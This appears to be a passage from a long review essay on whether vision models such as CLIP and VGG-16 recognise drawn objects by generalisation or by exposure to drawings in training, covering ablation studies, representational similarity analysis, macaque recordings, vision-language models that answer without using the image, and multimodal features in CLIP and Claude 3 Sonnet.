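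A higher score does not necessarily mean that more of a concept carried over from one style to another. A test is *out-of-distribution* for a model if it differs from that model's training data in some stated respect, here the style of depiction. ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for a network trained on photographs but not for CLIP, which was trained on images from the web. The web contains millions of sketches, cartoons and clip art images, many with captions that name their subject. CLIP could therefore have learned to recognise drawn dogs from drawings of dogs.

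### Duplicated images and familiar styles

The most obvious worry is that the training data contain the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that have them in ImageNet's training set. *Domain contamination*, which is harder to detect, occurs when the training data contain the style that a test treats as new, even if no test image is duplicated. A model trained on thousands of pencil drawings of dogs can do well on a new one without having carried the concept over from photographs.

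The 2023 study examined duplicates and close matches, measuring how similar two images were by comparing their CLIP vectors. CLIP recognised about 35% of the sketches that had no close match in its training data, and up to 69% of those with duplicates. This correlation doesn't show that the matches helped, since popular subjects may be both easier to recognise and more often copied. The study therefore removed the close matches and trained CLIP again. For each test sketch, it found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every image in a 200-million-image version of LAION that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million images, but accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%.

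The researchers concluded that close matches between training and test images could not explain most of CLIP's success, which seems right. But they removed only the drawings that resembled particular test images. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data but kept sketches of cats and teapots. A later count found at least 11 million renditions still in the most heavily pruned version of the dataset.

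### Training CLIP without drawings

That count comes from *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by largely the same group. They set out to remove the whole style from the training data. The 200 million images were too many to sort by hand, so they labelled a small sample and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The main criterion was texture. Photographs and realistic computer graphics with fine surface detail counted as natural, and pictures with flat or simplified surfaces counted as renditions. A photograph of a tattooed hand, for example, counted as ambiguous. One person did most of the labelling, at up to 1,000 images an hour. When two others relabelled 3,000 of the images, the majority label matched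 the original 93% of the time.

The researchers then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and kept two, one for detecting natural images and one for detecting renditions. They set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 98% of the images it accepted from a validation set were correct. These strict thresholds left almost 64% of the images unassigned, including many ordinary photographs. The rest formed LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. A few drawings probably ended up in LAION-Natural, which would make the experiment underestimate the effect of removing them.

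The test sets needed cleaning too. ImageNet-R is meant to contain only renditions, but of the 1,000 images that the group checked by hand, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. Several test sets came from DomainNet, which covers 345 kinds of object in six styles: photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and Quickdraw doodles. About a tenth of the DomainNet paintings that the group checked were natural images. The group ran the classifiers over every test set and kept only the images that clearly belonged.

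Finally, they trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other datasets of the same size. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the cleaned test sets.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images swapped for renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

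Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. Swapping renditions back into the dataset restored all the lost accuracy, so the drop is hard to attribute to anything else. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not check whether LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition contain the same kinds of object in the same proportions, so part of the recovery could come from having more examples of certain objects. Accuracy on natural images changed little, which suggests that this part is small.

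An accuracy of 17.8% is still far above chance on tests with hundreds of possible answers, so CLIP does learn something about drawings from photographs. But adding more photographs did not narrow the gap. The group repeated the comparison with training sets of between 4 million and 57 million images. At every size, the model trained only on natural images had around 40% of the accuracy of the model trained on a random sample on most rendition tests.

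### Effective robustness

Comparing raw accuracy on sketches can mislead when one model is better at everything. *Effective robustness*, which *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced, corrects for this. The idea is to plot many standard models by their accuracy on an ordinary test and on a shifted one, such as sketches, and fit a trend. The trend, β, predicts how well a model should do on the shifted test given its ordinary accuracy. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) writes the effective robustness of a model *f* as

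ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. Take the CLIP model from 2023 that was trained without close matches to the test sketches. It scored 68.3% on ordinary ImageNet images. Networks trained on ImageNet that reach this level typically get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, whereas this model got 44.8%, so its effective robustness was about 31 percentage points.

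By this measure, CLIP trained on LAION-Natural was as robust as CLIP trained on all of LAION when the shifted tests were still photographs, for example of objects in unusual positions. On renditions, it lost most of the advantage over the trend for networks trained on ImageNet. So the 31 points in 2023 probably depended heavily on the millions of drawings that remained after the pruning.

Research on effective robustness also gives a reason to expect the same result with more data. According to the 2022 paper, changing only the size of a training set moves a model along the trend but not above it. If that holds at larger scales, training CLIP on billions of photographs alone would make it better at sketches only as part of a general improvement. Nobody has tested this with a photograph-only dataset of that size.

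### Mixing drawings with photographs

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mixed their two datasets in different proportions, keeping the total number of images constant, to find which mixture gave the best accuracy across both natural images and renditions. The paper's text gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1, so the two ranges overlap only at 1:1. Either way, the best mixture had a much larger share of renditions than the web, where the group estimated that share at 8% to 14%.

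In another experiment, they added renditions to a fixed set of photographs. The more photographs a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. This is hard to explain if CLIP learns photographs and drawings separately. CLIP seems to learn much of what it needs about a dog's shape from photographs, and then to learn from a modest number of drawings how to apply this to drawings.

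### Leaving out one style at a time

LAION-Natural excludes every kind of rendition at once, so it cannot show whether paintings and clip art help a model with sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this on a smaller scale with DomainNet. They added selected styles to a base of captioned images, nearly all photographs, while keeping the total size similar. They then tested CLIP on 15 kinds of object, including lions, pizzas and saxophones, with all 345 DomainNet categories as possible answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

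| Training data | Sketch | Clip art | Painting | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 | 20.3 | 34.1 | 0.8 |
| Photographs and all styles except the tested one | 30.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 4.8 |
| Photographs, and the tested style for the other 330 objects | 19.2 | 17.1 | 31.4 | 2.0 |
| Photographs, all other styles, and the tested style for the other 330 objects | 28.1 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 1.7 |
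| The same, plus the 15 test objects in the tested style | 44.3 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 51.5 |

Adding other styles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the model was trained on no sketches from DomainNet. Most of the gain came from clip art and paintings, while infographics and doodles helped little or did slight harm. Sketches were the most useful addition for recognising clip art. Accuracy on paintings did not improve when other styles were added, perhaps because paintings often have nearly as much detail as photographs, so that the model had already learned from photographs most of what could carry over.

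Quickdraw doodles are a clear failure. Accuracy rose from 0.8% to 4.8%, which is better than chance but of little use. The doodles were often recognisable, since a model trained on doodles of the test objects got 51.5%. A model trained on doodles of the other 330 objects recognised about half of new doodles of those objects but only 1.7% of doodles of the 15 test objects, so what it learned about doodles barely carried over to other objects.

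Direct exposure made a large difference even for sketches, with accuracy rising to 44.3% when training included sketches of the test objects. When Kempf and colleagues added these sketches in stages, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added and peaked only when they had added them all.

### Why partial exposure can do worse than none

In the main experiment, the model was slightly worse at recognising a sketched object, such as a lion, after training on sketches of other things than after training on no sketches, although one would expect such training to help. It scored 28.1% with the partial exposure and 30.1% with none.

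Kempf and colleagues suspected that models learn a shortcut. If the training data contain sketches of dogs and 329 other things, but none of lions, a model can learn that sketches never show lions. Given a sketch of a lion, such a model will favour "dog" or another of the 330 things it has seen sketched. A model that never trained on sketches cannot have learned this correlation, so it is more likely to classify the lion by its shape.

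To test the explanation, they replaced the sketches of the 330 objects with sketches of things that were not among the possible answers. The model still learned what sketches look like, but the shortcut no longer pointed to any wrong answer on the test. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, above the 30.1% reached without any sketches. When photographs were the only other training data, the same change raised accuracy from 19.2% to 27.1%. Ordinary classifiers trained on labels instead of captions showed the same pattern, so the shortcut does not depend on CLIP's way of learning.

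Partial exposure harms recognition less consistently than the shortcut explanation would suggest. The drop on sketches was only two points, when results varied by about one point between training runs, and there was no drop on clip art when the other styles were present. With CC12M, a larger base dataset that already contained many drawings, partial exposure did slightly better than no exposure as long as the other styles were included. The gain from removing the shortcut is much larger and more convincing. It suggests that a small sample of a new style may teach a model to associate that style with particular subjects, unless the subjects are varied enough to prevent it.

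### Exposure or variety

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that web-scale training gives only an illusion of generalising to new styles, which is close to the truth for doodles but too strong for sketches. In the DomainNet experiments, accuracy on sketches was 19.5% after training on photographs alone and 44.3% with full exposure to sketches, a gap of 24.8 points. Training on other styles, without any DomainNet sketches, closed about 40% of the gap, and adding sketches of unrelated things raised that to about 70%. For Quickdraw doodles, other styles closed only 8% of the gap.

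The 70% figure also helps explain the puzzling result from 2023. After the pruning, CLIP's training data still contained photographs of dogs and sketches of many other things, and the model could combine what it learned from each. Kempf and colleagues suggest this explanation but say other factors could have contributed.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, describe how such combining could work. They trained networks on simple images with two controlled attributes, such as colour and shape, and withheld some of the combinations. More images of the same combinations did not help with the withheld ones, but a wider range of combinations did. With enough variety, the networks came to represent an image as a sum of one vector for each attribute. If CLIP represented objects and styles in this way, it could work out the vector for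 a sketch of a dog from three kinds of image it had seen:

sketch of a dog = photograph of a dog + (sketch of a cat − photograph of a cat)

The part in brackets is the effect of turning a photograph into a sketch, and it would be the same for every object. Uselis and colleagues prove that when representations have exactly this additive form, seeing two combinations for each value of an attribute is enough to get all the unseen combinations right. CLIP did better than chance on their tests but was far from perfect, so it probably has this structure only in part. The additive account covers new pairings of familiar objects and styles, but it does not explain why training on clip art and paintings helps with recognising sketches when the training data contains no sketches.

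No direct replication of either CLIP study, or reply to it, seems to have appeared by late 2026, but related work from that year also suggests that variety in training helps. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) repainted training images in other styles, much as Geirhos and colleagues had done. Using a larger pool of styles helped more than reusing a few. Diverse artistic styles also worked better than styles chosen to resemble the target images, which would be surprising if models benefited only from training on images similar to the test images. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators: performance on unseen combinations depended more on the number of distinct combinations in training than on the number of images.

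Other attempts to measure the effect of exposure are harder to interpret. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make a CLIP model forget DomainNet by training it until its internal activity for DomainNet images was hard to tell from its activity for random noise. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on Quickdraw. It also fell from 80.5% to 73.3% on DomainNet's photographs, but only from 32.3% to 30.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. If the model had forgotten sketches as a style, its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch should have fallen much more, so it seems to have lost something particular to DomainNet's images.

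Having seen similar images in training also does not guarantee success. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) took CLIP models that had received further training on some styles and tested them on others. Having a similar image in CLIP's original training data predicted success only weakly. How closely CLIP matched the test image to its correct label before the further training predicted success much better. This is partly because CLIP classifies an image by choosing the closest label. Still, the result implies that a drawing in the training data may contribute little if its caption does not say what the drawing shows.

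Developers rarely publish the training data of commercial models, so outsiders usually cannot retrain a model without a given style. Instead, they can test models on invented styles that the web is unlikely to contain. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues distorted photographs in six artificial ways, for example by rebuilding them from bent vertical lines or covering them with stickers. They compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who chose among 16 categories. The best models did about as well as the best person on three of the distortions and far better on the other three.

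Good performance on these images cannot come from having seen the same distortions in training, which is evidence that recognition depends on more than exposure. But exposure still helped a great deal. After training on the distortions, one large model went from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers. All six distortions start from photographs, and the three on which models far outdid people (stickers, overlaid shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares) leave parts of the original surface visible. Because a line drawing shows none of that surface, a model could do very well on these three and still depend on drawings in its training data to recognise a sketch.

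## What happens inside a vision model when a photograph becomes a drawing

When a classifier misnames a drawing, its representation of the drawing may lack the information needed to identify the object, or the information may be there in a form that the readout, which was trained on photographs, cannot use. Accuracy scores do not distinguish these cases, so researchers compare the network's activity for photographs and drawings layer by layer.

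### Comparing representations across styles

A change of style might alter the activity of every unit in a layer while preserving the relations between objects, so that the activity for a drawn dog is still more like that for a drawn cat than that for a drawn teapot. Directly comparing the activity for a photograph and a drawing of the same dog would miss these relations. *Representational similarity analysis* compares them. Suppose that three objects produce the following activity in a layer with only four units.

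| Object | Activity for the photograph | Activity for the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 0, 3 |
| Cat | 3, 4, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 1, 4 |
| Teapot | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 3, 0, 4, 1 |

The dissimilarity between two objects in the same style is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between their lists of numbers. For the photographs, it is 0.2 for dog and cat, 1.8 for cat and teapot, and 2.0 for dog and teapot. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes how to arrange such values in a *representational dissimilarity matrix*, a square table with a row and a column for each object and zeros on the diagonal.

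The drawings give the same three values. The last step is to rank the pairs in each style from most to least alike and correlate the two rankings. Here the correlation is 1, so the layer represents the relations between the objects identically in both styles. In a later layer, the drawings might instead give 0.3 for dog and cat, 0.1 for cat and teapot, and 0.2 for dog and teapot, while the photographs kept the same values. The pair most alike in photographs would then be the least alike in drawings, and the correlation would be −0.5.

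Comparing matrices removes the need to match the units of one system to those of another. As *Representational geometry* explains, this makes it easy to compare a network with a brain region, or either with people's judgements of similarity.

However, a readout can fail to transfer even when the correlation is perfect. In the toy layer, the drawings produce the same activity values as the photographs but in different units, so the activity for the photographed dog is uncorrelated with the activity for the drawn dog. A readout that labels an object an animal whenever the first unit is more active than the fourth gets all three photographs right and all three drawings wrong.

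### Where photographs and drawings diverge

Some early studies found that networks trained on photographs could not name drawings, while others found that drawings and photographs produced similar internal activity. *From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022) found both of these seemingly conflicting results in a single network, VGG-16, a CNN from 2014. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, with a pooling layer after each block to condense its output. Three fully connected layers follow, the last of which scores the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

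The test images showed 42 objects, half of them natural and half manufactured, each as a photograph without a background, a line drawing and a sketch. A professional artist made the drawings and sketches. The drawings had nearly the same contours as the photographs but very different colour and texture. The sketches had less detail and distorted some contours and the sizes of some parts. For comparison, 480 people each saw images in only one style and typed a one-word label for each image. The table gives the share of objects that people and different versions of VGG-16 named correctly.

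| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| VGG-16 trained on repainted ImageNet pictures | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| VGG-16 trained on photographs, late layers retrained on drawings | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

People found the drawings as easy as the photographs and the sketches slightly harder. The ordinary VGG-16 correctly classified 33 of the 42 photographs, six of the drawings and one of the sketches. With so few images, small differences between scores mean little, and even the gap between six drawings and one sketch was not statistically significant.

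Singer and colleagues then ran a representational similarity analysis at seven points in the network. In the raw pixels, photographs and drawings had little structure in common. Their similarity rose up to the fourth of the five pooling layers and then fell sharply towards the output. The similarity between photographs and sketches rose and fell in the same way but was lower, with a correlation near zero by the second-to-last layer. Drawings and sketches stayed similar throughout, so the late layers represented the two hand-drawn styles alike but differently from photographs.

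Part of the early rise in similarity does not come from learning, because a VGG-16 with random weights, which cannot recognise anything, showed a similar rise. Similar structure in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a concept that covers both styles. Training on photographs strengthened the similarity somewhat in the early and middle layers. It also caused the late drop, which the random network did not show.

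Despite the drop, the late layers kept some information about what the drawings showed. Singer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activity to tell natural objects from manufactured ones, and in the late layers it did better than chance for all three styles. They also asked 742 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three objects. For drawings and sketches, the similarities between objects in the late layers' activity matched these judgements to some degree, though less well than for photographs.

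However, a classifier trained on the network's activity for photographs did no better than chance on drawings or sketches, whereas one trained on drawings worked on sketches. The photograph-trained classifier failed to transfer even in the middle layers, where the structures were most alike. Singer and colleagues concluded that the network keeps information about drawings in a different format from information about photographs. The same happens in the toy layer, where the relations between objects survive but the readout fails. But the test used only 42 objects and one broad distinction, so it could easily have missed a weak effect.

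### Retraining the late layers

If the late layers are the problem, changing them should help. Training VGG-16 on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures, which discourage reliance on texture, made similarity drop less in the late layers, and the model then named half of the drawings correctly. So texture bias explains part of the failure.

Singer and colleagues also took the ordinary network, froze everything up to the fourth pooling layer, and retrained the rest on about 51,000 images from ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy on drawings rose from 0.14 to 0.79, not significantly below its accuracy on photographs. The frozen layers had learned only from photographs, yet they provided enough information to identify most of the drawings. A concept can therefore be recoverable from a network's representation even when the network gives the wrong answer, and the same could be true of a moral verdict.

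The retrained part was substantial, making up six of the network's 16 layers. It also learned from drawings of all 1,000 categories, so the experiment does not show that a network can learn to recognise drawings without being trained on any.

The score for sketches rose only to 0.21, which was not a statistically significant gain. Singer and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-Sketch may have been poor preparation for sparse, distorted sketches because it consists mostly of detailed drawings. Alternatively, they suggest, recognising such sketches may require a way of processing overall shape that networks like VGG-16 lack. In that case, the information would already be missing from the middle layers, and retraining the late layers would not recover it.

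CLIP's failure on Quickdraw doodles also seems to begin before the final layers. Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP's final vectors for doodles lay far from those for other styles. They suspected that the captions were the cause, since half of them named the style, and retrained the model with captions that named only the object. The vectors for doodles moved closer to the others, but accuracy on objects that the model had never seen as doodles fell from 1.7% to 0.7%. In the middle of the network, doodles still produced different activity from other styles and depended on different units, so the model had not learned a shared way to compute the final vectors. Retraining a readout would probably not be enough for this style.

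### Monkeys and a fixed readout

Primates are a useful comparison because they recognise objects in many styles and researchers can record from the relevant part of their brains. The inferotemporal cortex is a late stage of visual processing, and its activity can predict how well people tell objects apart in naturalistic images. For *Inferotemporal Cortex Underlies Primate Generalization Capabilities and Brain-Aligned Models Generalize Better* (2024), I Gusti Bagus, Bocini and colleagues recorded from this area in two macaques while the animals viewed ten kinds of object in 13 styles. They fitted a linear decoder, the equivalent of a linear probe, to the responses to one naturalistic style. Without further fitting, the decoder could also identify objects from the responses to other styles, including cartoons, paintings, sketches and silhouettes.

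VGG-16 failed roughly the same test. If a fixed linear readout works across styles, the brain must have handled much of the difference in style before that point, so later stages would not need a separate way of reading drawings. But the tasks differed, since the monkey decoder chose between two of ten familiar kinds of object, while the VGG-16 classifier had to apply a broad distinction to objects it had not seen.

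The decoder's match with human accuracy is also an estimate, because the recordings covered too few neural sites. The researchers extrapolated the growth in accuracy and calculated that about 800 sites and 1,000 training images would be enough to match people on the unfamiliar styles. They could not establish how much their subjects had already seen of those styles. Laboratory monkeys have presumably seen far fewer cartoons than CLIP has, but people have seen many.

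I Gusti Bagus and colleagues then applied the same procedure to 155 artificial networks. Networks whose activity better predicted the monkeys' neural responses also generalised better to new styles, but the correlation was 0.46, which leaves most of the variation between networks unexplained. Training one network to resemble the monkey data more closely did raise its accuracy on new styles, while further training on ImageNet alone did not.

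Macaques can also recognise sketches. In *Probing the Neural Basis of Visual Abstraction*, Qudrat, Taghian Alamooti and colleagues (2025) showed two macaques 1,000 Quickdraw doodles for a tenth of a second each. After each doodle, the monkey chose between two objects. Both monkeys were right more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A linear decoder using recordings from 384 sites in the inferotemporal cortex reached about 83% accuracy.

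The researchers say that macaques and AlexNet recognise sketches similarly. Doodles that were hard for the monkeys also tended to be hard for AlexNet, with a correlation of 0.42, about as high as the noise in the monkeys' data allows. AlexNet scores only 10% to 12% on ImageNet-Sketch, but that test involves choosing among 1,000 objects, which is much harder than choosing between two. The two-object task may require only a crude sense of shape, which both AlexNet and a macaque could have.

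### Unused information in vision-language models

The late layers of VGG-16, an older model, did little except sort images into ImageNet categories. Vision-language models can answer many kinds of question, but much of what their visual encoders represent still does not affect their answers.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with direct readouts of their own visual encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. The full models did much worse, often close to chance. The visual information remained accessible throughout the model, and fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector. The problem persists in more recent work. *Sophon* (2026) reports that linear probes could read spatial direction from five visual encoders with 83% to 85% accuracy, while the vision-language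 models it tested answered at chance.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors arise this way by asking two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether a probe of its internal activity could still locate the object and rank the right word, such as "red", above its competitors. It could in 84.4% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Because a probe can find evidence that is not really there, they also calculated conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

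A further experiment supports this reading, though it left most errors uncorrected. Veikherman and colleagues increased the models' attention to the relevant part of the image, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected the evidence and 12% of those where it had not.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a late loss of information that resembles the one in VGG-16. It tested models on images altered so that the correct count differed from the familiar one. When the Qwen models wrongly gave the familiar number, a probe at some middle layer had favoured the correct one in 49.8% of the smaller model's errors and 62.5% of the larger model's. Later layers then shifted towards the familiar number. This bias comes from the language model's prior for the familiar number, whereas the bias towards photographs in VGG-16's late layers came from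 training on photographs.

These studies used photographs or altered images rather than changes of style, so they cannot show how often the same thing happens with drawings. But they make it likely that some failures on drawings are readout failures, as in VGG-16.

### Where vision-language models look in a sketch

In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (October 2026), Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues asked five open models where a named part of a sketch was, such as the handle of a cup, and recorded which areas the models attended to. In a transformer, *attention heads* determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones, including the tokens that represent patches of an image. For each question, the researchers selected the three heads that attended most strongly to the image and concentrated on a small area. They combined the attention from these heads into a map and compared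 it with the true position of the part.

The best model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, put the peak of its attention on the right part in 46% of cases, and on the right object in sketched scenes in 61%. CLIPSeg, which was trained to mark out regions, scored 56% and 67%, so LLaVA's attention was a fairly good, though rough, guide without such training. On the sketches of single objects, the highlighted area overlapped the part at least slightly in 73% of cases and closely in only 6%. Close matches are rare partly because the method always highlights a fifth of the image, whatever the size of the part.

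The heads it selected were in a narrow band of layers. This band was about 35% to 45% of the way through the language model in the three models built on Vicuna, and 50% to 65% in the two DeepSeek models. Its position hardly changed between single objects and scenes, and about half of each model's ten most frequently selected heads were the same for both. These models cover only two families of language model, so it is hard to tell how general this pattern is.

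Utintu and colleagues tested whether these heads affect the answer. They switched off the three most frequently selected heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B, asked the model whether a part was on the left or right of the sketch, and measured how much higher it scored the correct side than the wrong one.

| Heads switched off | Average margin for the correct side | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 70.1 |
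| The three most frequently selected | 0.736 | 71.3 |
| Three others in the same layers | 0.844 | 69.5 |
| Three at random | 0.854 | 70.1 |

Removing the three selected heads lowered the margin by 0.118, compared with 0.010 for other heads in the same layers, so the selected heads carry some of the information about position. But accuracy did not fall, so either other heads carry enough of the same information or these three rarely determine the answer. The model has 1,600 heads, so a small effect is not surprising.

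A pilot experiment tracked attention as an image lost detail, from a colour photograph to a greyscale version and then three increasingly sparse sketches. Attention landed on the right part less and less often but became only slightly more spread out, so it was still focused about as narrowly, but on the wrong part. The layer with the most selected heads also moved earlier as the sketches became sparser, although the band of layers where these heads were concentrated had been stable between objects and scenes.

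A model does not necessarily use what it attends to. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that vision-language models often attend to the relevant evidence in an image even when they answer wrongly. The loss of localisation on sparse sketches is a different problem, because a model that attends to the wrong area is less likely to pick up the information it needs.

### Correct answers without the image

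Utintu and colleagues also tested nine models, including small commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on the order in which people draw the parts of an object. Each model received a finished sketch, the name of the object and a shuffled list of its parts, and had to put the parts in the order the person had drawn them. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 put 88% of pairs of parts in the right order, and the other two commercial models 81% and 83%.

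For eight of the nine models, the models' answers agreed more closely with human drawings when the object was one that people draw in a consistent order. More than 90% of people draw the parts of a suitcase or an aeroplane in the same order, but fewer than 40% do so for an angel or a pig. One possible explanation is that the models could detect how a sketch was put together.

The controls contradict this. Utintu and colleagues replaced the sketch with a blank canvas, removed it, or substituted a sketch of something else, while keeping the text the same. In 18 comparisons across two models, the real sketch never gave significantly better results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ordered 79% of pairs correctly with the sketch, 79% with the blank canvas and 83% with no image. When it had to choose which of two equally plausible orders belonged to a given sketch, it performed at chance with or without the sketch.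 The name and the list of parts were enough for it to reproduce the usual drawing order, which it must have learned elsewhere.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen. The other model in the controls, LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordered parts no better than chance even with the real sketch, so removing the sketch could hardly have lowered its score. Utintu and colleagues did not run the controls on the commercial models, although the same explanation probably applies to them. A finished sketch seldom shows which part was drawn first, so even a person who sees it clearly might have to rely on convention. Qwen may still be able to see the sketch, but a high score on this task is no evidence that it can.

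The problem extends beyond sketches. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, and they often described details of pictures they had not been shown. Lucky guesses would explain some of this accuracy, but far from all of it. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, outscored radiologists and leading vision-language models on the benchmark's held-out questions.

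Asadi and colleagues also found that models scored lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess. A control that uses this instruction can therefore underestimate how much models can infer from the text alone. It is better to leave the image out without comment, or to replace it with an unrelated image, as Utintu and colleagues did.

How much this matters depends on what the question reveals. If a model is shown a sketch and asked "What is this?", the text gives no clue, so a model that names the object has got the answer from the drawing. The SEVA readouts received no text at all, and in Gupta and colleagues' counting task, only the sketch showed which object to count. These results are fairly safe evidence of perception. A correct answer to "Why did the man take the injured woman's purse?" is not, because the question itself describes the theft.

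Even when an answer depends on the image, the language model may contribute more to it than the visual encoder does. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted how information from different parts of an image could combine in three models built on CLIP. The language model largely made up for the weaker visual representations. With a sparse sketch, a model might combine a few recognisable strokes with what it has learned about objects. People probably do this too, but it works best when the sketch shows something typical.

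This reliance on expectation shows when the model is asked about things that are not in the picture. Utintu and colleagues asked it about parts that belonged to other objects, and it never pointed out that they were missing. When asked to find the bell of an aeroplane, it placed the bell at the top of the wing.

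## Features in language models that respond to a concept in prose, code and images

A value that developers train into a model through text is more likely to affect how the model responds to a photograph if the text and the photograph activate the same features. Researchers have looked for such shared features since 2021, first in CLIP and later in language models.

### Neurons in CLIP

In 2005, neuroscientists described single neurons in the human brain that responded to one person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes similar units of a network, also called neurons, in CLIP's image encoder. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". A face-detecting neuron in an older image classifier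 barely responded to drawings of faces or to text.

CLIP's image encoder received all of these as images, including the written word. Goh and colleagues think the training task explains the result, because the encoder has to learn the topics of captions to match them with pictures. CLIP had trained on many drawings, so the neurons are not evidence that it carried a concept over to a new style.

Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees. Of the images that activated it most strongly, more than 90% were related to Trump. The neuron responded to caricatures and effigies of him in many media, and more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence. The Spider-Man neuron also responded to ordinary spiders. These neurons seem to respond to things that tend to appear together, and the researchers compare them to topics.

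Such associations can cause errors. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, describes a "finance" neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron. They also found a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism. So a neuron can respond to many kinds of input without representing the concept its label suggests.

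A few neurons responded to morally relevant content. One "toxic" neuron responded to both hate speech and sexual content, which call for different moral judgements. A readout that relied on this neuron alone could not distinguish the two, even if the neuron worked well across styles.

CLIP could often tell that a photograph showed San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was spread over many neurons, perhaps as a direction in their combined activity. Later studies used sparse autoencoders to search for such directions.

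### Bridges, software bugs and hidden cameras

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that also accepts images. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of the model's middle layer as it processed text. The largest had about 34 million candidate features. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the model read the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese or Greek, this feature was on average the most active of all. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder had learned its features from text alone.

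Another feature responded to errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme and on attempts to divide by zero, but not on a spelling mistake in an English sentence. It therefore tracked something more general than a spelling pattern. Strengthening the feature made the model predict an error message for correct code. Reversing it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug.

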